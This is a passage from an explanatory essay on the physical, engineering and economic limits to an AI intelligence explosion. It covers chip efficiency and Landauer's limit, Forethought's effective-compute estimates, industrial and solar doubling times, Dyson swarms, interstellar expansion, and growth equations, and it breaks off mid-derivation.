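Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all processors, could become. They measured efficiency in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of two numbers. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Each reliable switch requires between 10 and 350 times Landauer's limit, and an operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.

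Sampling from these and other ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The circuit for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time of the estimate, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The uncertainty is large, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

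Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a more pessimistic estimate, that conventional CMOS is only about ten times away from its own limit at the level of individual devices. On either estimate, chip designers will need a different technology to approach Landauer's limit.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the computer has lost information and must release heat.

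A *reversible* computer uses only operations that it could run backwards. One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves two of them unchanged and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits, so the gate loses no information.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any computation using only reversible operations. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. So in principle there is no minimum energy per operation.

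In practice, the backward run of a reversible computation takes extra time, and storing the intermediate results takes extra memory. Circuits also tend to waste less energy only when they run slowly. *Optimal control of bit erasure* found that DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, gives off the least heat when it changes very slowly. A reversible computer also has to erase its errors. If one operation in a million produces a wrong bit, removing the errors uses at least a millionth of Landauer's limit per operation. Such a machine could still use up to a million times less energy than an irreversible one.

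Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Ho and colleagues left these circuits out of their estimate because chip designers would have to change their devices substantially to use reversible computing. Reversible computing is a good reason not to treat Landauer's limit as a ceiling on intelligence, but nobody knows how far below that limit a practical machine could bring its energy use per operation.

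### Lloyd's bounds for a kilogram of matter

Even a computer that gives off no heat has a maximum speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another. For a system with average energy *E*, this time is at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second.

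A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*². Putting this into Lloyd's formula gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The number of processors doesn't affect the total, because ten times as many would each get a tenth of the energy and run a tenth as fast. Entropy similarly limits the laptop's memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

To reach these limits, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than 500 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

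Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Such a computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Energy supply and heat removal limit irreversible machines long before they reach the maximum rate at which matter can perform operations.

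### Estimating the room left for chips and energy

Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, early 2025) estimates how much further AI could progress before reaching physical limits. It measures this progress in effective compute, which can grow through better software, better chips or more chips.

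To estimate how much more efficient chips could become, Forethought starts from Landauer's limit, rounded down to 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is three million times its figure for 2025 chips, 10¹³ operations per joule. The difference is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reports as about 6.

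Landauer's limit follows from physics, but the figure of 10 erasures per operation is a guess. Ho and colleagues' range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation suggests that ordinary circuits would erase many more bits. If every switch erased one bit, the room for improvement would be between 4 and 6 orders of magnitude. Reversible circuits could raise it above 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought uses energy to estimate how far the number of chips could grow. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, or between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total. Forethought supposes that AI's share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reports as about 5. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply the energy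 supply by a further billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.4 × 10¹² watts. Three thousand times as much is 10¹⁶ watts, or 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light they receive would have to catch 30% of that sunlight, which is physically possible but would take up an enormous part of the planet. A billion times 10¹⁶ watts is 10²⁵, well within the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶. These figures leave out how long it would take to build all this.

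Energy is a sensible measure for the distant future, but today chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

### The software estimate

Forethought's estimate for software compares AI training with human learning. It assumes that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so growing up and becoming an expert over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. It puts the training of "GPT-6" at 10²⁹ operations, assuming that the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matches the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than a human's, which gives the estimate of five orders of magnitude.

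Human learning could be improved on too, and Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this. The figures come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, in which Davidson and Tom Houlden guess how much each of seven improvements would contribute:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
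| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human genetic variants | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lower figures gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the upper figures gives 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10 orders, which lowered the upper end by a factor of ten thousand.

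The largest entry relies on a rule from language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years, which is far too little for its size by that rule. But nobody has shown that the rule applies to brains, and a second of seeing and hearing may contain much more than one piece of data.

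Adding the five orders of magnitude from the comparison with humans to the range of 4 to 10 gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about 13 in its summary and about 12 in its main text, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The next table sets out the whole estimate, using 12 for software.

| Step | Calculation | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
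|---|---|---|---|
| Match human learning | 10²⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ | 5 | A forecast and a rough estimate of the brain |
| Improve on human learning | Seven factors | 4 to 10, midpoint 7 | Guesses |
| Better chips | 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ | 6.5, reported as 6 | Physics and a guess about erasures |
| Larger share of electricity | 100 | 2 | Guess |
| Solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 3.5 | Mostly physics |
| All the Sun's output | 10⁹ | 9 | Physics |

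Forethought's rounded totals are 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth and 32 using all the Sun's energy. If software can still improve by 13 orders of magnitude, the totals rise to 24 and 33.

Software is by far the weakest part of the estimate. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden could find was a factor of 100 over three years, for GPT-2-level models. Twelve orders of magnitude would require six successive gains of that size. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers" and single out the limits of software as especially uncertain.

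Davidson and Houlden's estimate is about how much more capable a system could become if its developers kept the amount of training computation fixed. It doesn't mean that somebody could train a human-level AI with a trillionth of the computation. If 10²⁹ operations were needed at first, a trillionth would be 10¹⁷, which an H100 chip can perform in under two minutes. Davidson and Houlden think the limits on reducing the computation needed for a given capability are much closer.

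### Checking the assumptions against 2026 figures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In December, Our World in Data reported that training it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model, based on a database from the research institute Epoch AI. That is about a hundredth of the 10²⁹ that Forethought assumed for a model of that name. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026. With either figure, the gap between AI and human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about three, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to about 10.

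The true figure could be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training computation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, although a 4-bit operation takes much less energy than a 16-bit one.

A run of 10²⁹ operations is still some way off. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site would need almost two years for 10²⁹. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest runs would reach 10²⁹ around 2029.

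The comparison also assumes that GPT-6 Astra's operations are as useful as the brain's. Chandra and colleagues found AI agents much better at assigned physics calculations than at choosing which problem to pursue. If the model's operations are less useful than the brain's overall, AI would have to improve by more than three orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do.

Forethought's figure for chips, 10¹³ operations per joule, is better supported. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule for the best chip at the time. Two more years of 40% improvement would bring that to about 4 × 10¹². Chips often work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would make it 8 × 10¹², close to Forethought's figure.

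Whole data centres are less efficient than the best chips, because some of the electricity goes to cooling and other equipment and not every chip is as efficient as the best. Epoch AI lists one built by Amazon for Anthropic that has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and uses 1.1 billion watts. That is about 6 × 10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule, or 1.3 × 10¹² at 8 bits. Landauer's limit is more than seven orders of magnitude away from this efficiency.

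Counting operations also misses some progress in hardware. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

These updates lower the software estimate by about two orders of magnitude and may raise the chip estimate by one. With energy captured on Earth, the total is still above 20 orders of magnitude. Only much larger errors would bring the physical limits close to present systems.

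### Light delay inside a single mind

A mind's parts have to exchange signals, and no signal travels faster than light. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers about 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could exchange signals between its furthest parts as quickly as a brain does. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the distance is 300 kilometres.

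Such a machine could do far more computing than a brain, even though it could lose heat only through its surface. A sphere 450 kilometres across at room temperature can radiate about 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At Landauer's limit and 10 erasures per operation, that power allows 10³⁴ operations per second, 19 orders of magnitude more than Forethought's figure for the brain. The speed of light therefore doesn't limit a single mind to anything near human size.

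A mind that thinks faster has to be smaller if its parts are to stay as closely connected. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a signal can cross the brain in the time of one or two firings. An H100 completes a step every 0.55 billionths of a second, and Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in that time. A machine that a signal could cross in one and a half of these steps would be at most about 25 centimetres wide. A signal takes about 6,000 steps to cross a data centre one kilometre wide.

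Designers can deal with the delay by dividing the work so that distant parts rarely need to communicate. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have to work like this, because each of its bits could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Some problems don't divide well because each step needs the result of the one before, and for those a compact machine is better than a large one. Lloyd finds that the delay stops mattering only when the computer is so dense that it becomes a black hole.

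At larger scales, the delay makes it hard to have a single mind. If computers surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance to use all its energy, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross between opposite sides. Each region could have a great many thoughts before a signal arrived from the far side. The nine orders of magnitude from the Sun's output would therefore be more useful for running many separate minds than for making one mind think quickly.

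### How much intelligence a factor of ten buys

Converting a computing budget of 20 or 30 orders of magnitude into an estimate of intelligence requires a separate assumption. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* bases its conversion on past models. If effective compute keeps improving capabilities as it has recently, the remaining software improvements would produce about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology would add about two more, and greater chip production two to five. But that trend would have to hold over a range billions of times wider than anyone has tested, and intelligence might level off well below the physical limits.

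Davidson and Houlden also suggest that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime of learning would add very roughly 30 IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 100. Twelve orders of magnitude more computation would then add about 1,200 points. This number has no clear meaning, because IQ measures people relative to one another, and fewer than one person in ten billion should score even 100 points above the average.

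The value of extra computing also depends on the task. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play would need about 10²³ times as much computing to search 15 moves further ahead, counting both players' moves. Extra computing helps far more when a program is searching for a proof and a checker can recognise a correct one. Designing better minds probably involves problems of both kinds, but nobody has measured the proportions.

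## How fast resources can be gathered across Earth and space

Physics allows far more computing than exists today, but someone first has to build the chips, the factories that make them and the power stations. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, noticed that people were confident about the speed of self-improvement but disagreed about what it would be. Some expected it to be too fast for society to keep up, leaving a single winner, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. He asked an email list which factor would limit the speed most, and suggested seven: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and signal delays set by the speed of light.

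### Replies to Sandberg's list

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore (2011) replied that none of the seven possible limits is likely to prevent an explosion once a machine can understand and improve its own design. They expect money to be plentiful by then, since industry would want such a machine and governments would race to have it first, as in the Apollo programme. If the machine's software is too complicated for it to improve, they say, it can move to faster hardware instead.

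A shortage of hardware might slow growth at first. If the first self-improving machine needs one of the world's best supercomputers, Goertzel and Loosemore think people could build perhaps hundreds of copies, but probably not a million within a couple of years. They expect the copies to help make better hardware, which would limit the shortage to the early stages.

They are not very worried about bandwidth between machines, because research divides into many separate problems. Bandwidth could matter more inside one machine. If every item in working memory must connect with every other, ten times as many items need about a hundred times as many connections. But they argue that neurons are so slow that engineers could speed up a brain-like machine about a thousandfold before bandwidth or light delay became a limit.

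Goertzel and Loosemore defend only the claim that intelligence could grow to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, and think nobody can yet say anything sensible about growth past that. They would also count a rise that took a century as an explosion of sorts, and a thousandfold rise in a century is about one doubling every ten years. So even if all their replies are right, Sandberg's question about speed remains mostly open.

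### Experiments with a fixed duration

Gathering empirical information is the hardest item on the list to dismiss. Goertzel and Loosemore accept that some experiments may not go faster however many minds work on them. But they think the shortage of scientists holds research back more than nature does, since companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is slow. They argue that it would be a coincidence if laboratories were short of scientists and were also already running experiments as fast as possible, and that with twice as many scientists, some would find faster methods.

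That last point is convincing, but it supports only some increase in speed, not a thousandfold one. The coincidence also isn't so strange, because a laboratory that divides its budget sensibly hires scientists until another one would add no more than the same money spent on equipment. Both will then seem scarce, and doubling one alone will help less than doubling both.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, collected the durations of many industrial processes for the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). An advanced chip takes about 90 days to produce. The cell cultures that produce some drugs take 30 to 60 days, and precast concrete takes two weeks to cure. Binder assumes that AI could cut the chip's production time to a third of that, but leaves the times for cell cultures and concrete unchanged because biology and chemistry set them.

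Suppose designing a chip takes a year and making the first ones takes 90 days. If the designers think 1,000 times faster, the design takes about nine hours, but the whole cycle only shrinks from 455 days to about 90, a fivefold gain. If production also falls to 30 days, the gain is fifteenfold. To get a thousandfold gain, the factory would have to turn blank silicon into finished chips in about two hours.

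Designers can avoid some of this waiting by putting many test circuits into one batch and simulating whatever they already understand well. Goertzel and Loosemore suggest that a clever enough experimenter could avoid waiting for a silicon crystal to grow by running tiny experiments that yield the same information sooner. Experiments on AI software need computing power but no concrete or cells, so a machine could improve its software for some time before slow processes held it back. Goertzel and Loosemore's most striking prediction is that a thousand years of new science and technology might arrive in one year. However, they point out that this depends on physical experiments keeping pace, and on Binder's figures many would not.

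### Delays in software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought's Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which better AI could help to produce better AI. Each has its own delay:

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and tools | About three months to train a new leading model |
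| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and print chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

Other steps are quicker or slower than these. Adjusting an existing model can take days. A new chip design can often go straight into production, whereas a new chipmaking machine has to be built and installed first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds, for redesigning the instructions and tools around a model, to decades, for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The quickest changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeating them would probably soon stop helping.

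Forethought expects the software loop to start first because it needs no physical work. In one of its scenarios, software progress raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and further growth has to wait for chips and factories. Growth would appear to plateau, although nothing had reached a ceiling. In another scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making before anyone notices a slowdown.

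It is hard to say how far the delays could shrink. Forethought finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double in about a day, compared with about three months recently. The 12 orders of magnitude that it allows for software are about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at the recent pace and 40 days at the faster one. As evidence, it points out that engineers can test some software changes in a day, and that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days. This evidence is weak because quick software changes run out, as Forethought accepts, and because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, so factories might need longer to reproduce general-purpose chips.

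### How fast an automated economy could double

The slowest loop depends on much of the rest of industry, because a chip factory needs steel, concrete, machinery and power. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast industry could grow if robots and AI did all the work. Today, a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, but that obstacle would disappear if factories could also make robots to staff them.

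Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and adds data on what equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which the whole system can reproduce itself. The simplest case is an economy that produces only machines. If each machine makes 0.6 new ones a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in (ln 2)/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

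The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* mainly assumes full automation using today's production methods, with no other new technology. It also assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of a person paid $30 an hour, and that a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures in the table, which comes from that part of the paper, are for factories that run day and night with pauses for maintenance. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

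| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free and all output is reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to start producing | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The allowance for energy may be too small. Binder calculates separately that if the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar power and batteries at the costs expected in 2030, the growth rate would be 0.45, even before accounting for construction delays and consumption. The rate in the second row also falls, from 0.79 to 0.46, if the robot bodies and the computing both cost ten times as much.

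Delays take a larger share of growth as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines reproduce at a rate *g* once they are working, but take *L* years to start. The growth rate *r* then satisfies

*r* = *g* × e^(−*rL*)

The last factor appears because the machines that start work today came from the output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. With *g* at 0.8 and a delay of half a year, *r* is about 0.59. Making the machines ten times as productive raises *r* only fourfold, to about 2.4. Productivity gains therefore have diminishing returns unless the delay also gets shorter.

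#### Factories, power and data centres

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as about the best current practice. Most factories take one to two years, and a chip factory then needs more time before most of its chips work. Buyers also wait years for some equipment, such as large power transformers, which take about three months to make. Binder's more detailed calculation counts only the three months and assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays. These assumptions are reasonable for a mature robot economy, but a boom would start with today's queues and permits.

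AI-driven industrial growth would start from today's mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this growth sector by sector, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Power output grows more slowly, because the industry is already large and needs expensive infrastructure. It cannot double within the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the next about two more.

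Data centres could expand before all of this happens. AI uses at most about 0.3% of the world's electricity, so its owners could multiply their supply many times by outbidding other users. Chips may be harder to get. In a comment on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a LessWrong post of the first part, a reader suggested that the most advanced chip factories could be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year, but probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. Binder had to add robots and AI chips to the table of past purchases, so the table is better evidence about steel and concrete.

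#### Faster methods

Faster methods than today's are available. Companies chose present methods when labour was expensive, so these methods use a lot of machinery to save workers. A steel mill of 1947 employed more people but used less equipment for each tonne of steel, which makes it the better choice when robots are cheap and equipment is scarce. Binder gets a doubling time of four to eight months by combining older methods with cheaper plant that wears out sooner, and by leaving out offices and other things that only human workers need.

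New technology could shorten this further. An energy system cannot reproduce itself until it has generated as much energy as was used to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers make them to survive for decades outdoors. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system that lasts one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, and finds that it would take about ten days. Counting the factories and transport, the doubling time for designs of this kind is between about ten days and a month. They rely on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and building enough of them to supply around five or six times the world's present power use would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, with their longer supply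 chains, could be slower.

Forethought estimates that chip production on Earth has room to grow by five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings. That growth would take 37 years if production doubled every 2.2 years, about eight years if it doubled every six months, and less than a year and a half if it doubled every month.

#### Doubts about explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine arguments against such growth and thought most of them were unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how much physical bottlenecks in production would matter. Binder's work resolves much of that uncertainty for heavy industry.

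The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt that an economy could sustain growth of even 30% a year. The first is that research has diminishing returns, but this doesn't affect Binder's estimate, which assumes no research. The second is that somebody has to want the goods. If factory owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a good objection to assuming that the economy reinvests everything, but it is weaker if the buyers are governments that want weapons or AI companies that want computing power. In Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvests only half its output still doubles every 20 months.

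### Taking Mercury apart

Collecting all the Sun's energy would provide roughly a billion times as much power as solar power on Earth can supply. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how automated machines could do this by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun.

The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to throw material into space and turn it into collectors, which send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. On these figures, one square metre of collector can lift enough material in a year to make more than 100 square metres of new collector. Processing the material and putting the collectors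 into orbit is slower, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for it. The machines take the planet apart in about 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

All this requires factories that can mine, refine and build without human help, which nobody has made. If they are possible, the exact assumptions about them do not matter much. A plant that grows a hundredfold in each cycle needs only five cycles to grow ten billionfold, so even a much less productive plant would take decades or centuries rather than millions of years.

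### Cubic growth between the stars

After that, the nearest large source of energy is another star, and growth follows a different pattern. If ships spread in all directions at a constant speed *v*, after *t* years they have reached a sphere of radius *vt* and volume (4/3)π(*vt*)³. If stars are evenly spread, the resources within reach therefore grow with the cube of time.

Doubling the volume requires multiplying the radius by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so after 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes another 260 years. After 10,000 years, it takes 2,600. Faster ships reach more stars by any given date, but the doubling times stay the same because *v* cancels out. The volume's annual growth rate is 3/*t*, or 0.3% after 1,000 years. An economy that kept doubling every year would grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁸ in the 260 years after year 1,000, while the volume it could draw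 on would only double.

Even growth with the cube of time is an overestimate. Ships need time to slow down and build at each star, and most of our galaxy's stars lie in a disc roughly 1,000 light years thick. Once the expansion has filled the thickness of the disc, it can only spread sideways, and growth falls to about the square of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy might be more intelligent than one with the resources of a star, but it would take a long time to get there.

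As long as nothing travels faster than light, no design for a mind can remove this limit on how fast it gathers resources. The total it can gather is also limited, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach about four billion galaxies. If each had as many stars as ours, they would hold about 10²¹ stars.

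#### The cost of reaching other galaxies

Launching the probes would take surprisingly little of the Dyson swarm's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending them directly to every reachable galaxy, since a long trip through empty space needs no more fuel than a short one. Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else is needed. The swarm powers the launch, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. The last two columns of the table show how long the launches would need all the swarm's power.

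| Method of braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | 30-gram replicator | 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| The expansion of the universe | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

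The figures include spare probes because a collision with a speck of dust at these speeds is like a grenade explosion. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for 40 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed, to be confident that one arrives.

"Eternity in Six Hours" gets the six hours in its title by assuming a 30-gram replicator. It defends this mass by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and water, and nobody knows how to make a seed that builds a factory on an asteroid. The alternative figure of 500 tonnes comes from a detailed 1980 design for a replicator that would take 500 years to copy itself. Using the heavier replicator multiplies the launch energy, and the time needed to collect it, by almost 17 million. Even the longest collection time is short compared with the journey, however,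 since the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away.

### Whether distant minds are one mind

More resources could make one mind greater or support more separate minds. Distance favours separate minds, as it does with computers spread around the Sun, and the delays between stars are far longer. Sending a question from the Sun to the nearest star and receiving an answer would take about eight and a half years. Two research groups could still work together at that distance, as scholars once did by letter. But if they thought 1,000 times faster than people, the wait would seem to last 8,500 years, which is longer than written history.

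A mind spread across space could remain a single mind by thinking slowly. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a mind that used information from all of it at every step could take 10,000 steps in a billion years. Signals can cross a brain 10,000 times in about 15 seconds.

Even if copies of a mind count as one mind while they share the same memories and aims, self-improvement would soon make them different minds. If the minds at each star redesigned themselves every three months, a description of the latest design would arrive from the nearest star 17 generations out of date. Each star would follow its own line of designs, and would often have made a discovery itself before the news arrived. On a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, one speaker expects humanity's descendants to spread too far apart to coordinate, and suggests deciding beforehand on some things that should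 be true of all of them.

Separate minds could still divide up an enormous search for a proof, but if they are in different galaxies, news that one has found it may take billions of years to reach the others.

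## Mathematical models of acceleration and plateau

Slow experiments, limits on chip production and the distances between stars slow the growth of capability, while better AI researchers speed it up. Mathematical models combine such effects to predict whether growth will accelerate, slow down or stop. Most represent capability as a single number, *A*, and relate how fast *A* rises to its current value.

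### The growth equation

Economists usually start from this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly a more capable system speeds up further progress. When *A* doubles, the speed grows by a factor of 2ʳ. If *r* is 1, the speed doubles too, so every doubling of *A* takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last if *r* is 0.5, and half as long if *r* is 2.

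When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The model then has a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which *A* becomes infinite. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| *r* | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 15 | Year 19 | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | Never |
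| 1 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.3 | 16 | 400 | Year 20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10 | – | – | Year 10 |

No value of *r* gives a ceiling. Even if *r* is −1 and progress slows as *A* rises, *A* eventually passes every level. The equation describes only the rate of growth, so anyone who believes in a ceiling has to add it separately.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a January 2018 post on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that he saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the human population's annual growth rate had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%. The economist Michael Kremer had found in 1993 that over the last million years this rate was roughly proportional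 to the population's size, which corresponds to an *r* of 2. The population therefore did grow faster than exponentially, but this ended in the twentieth century with the population still in the billions.

### Deriving *r* from research effort

Many recent models of self-improvement get *r* from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

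Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential when the number of researchers is fixed.

The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power available for research. The amount of research labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

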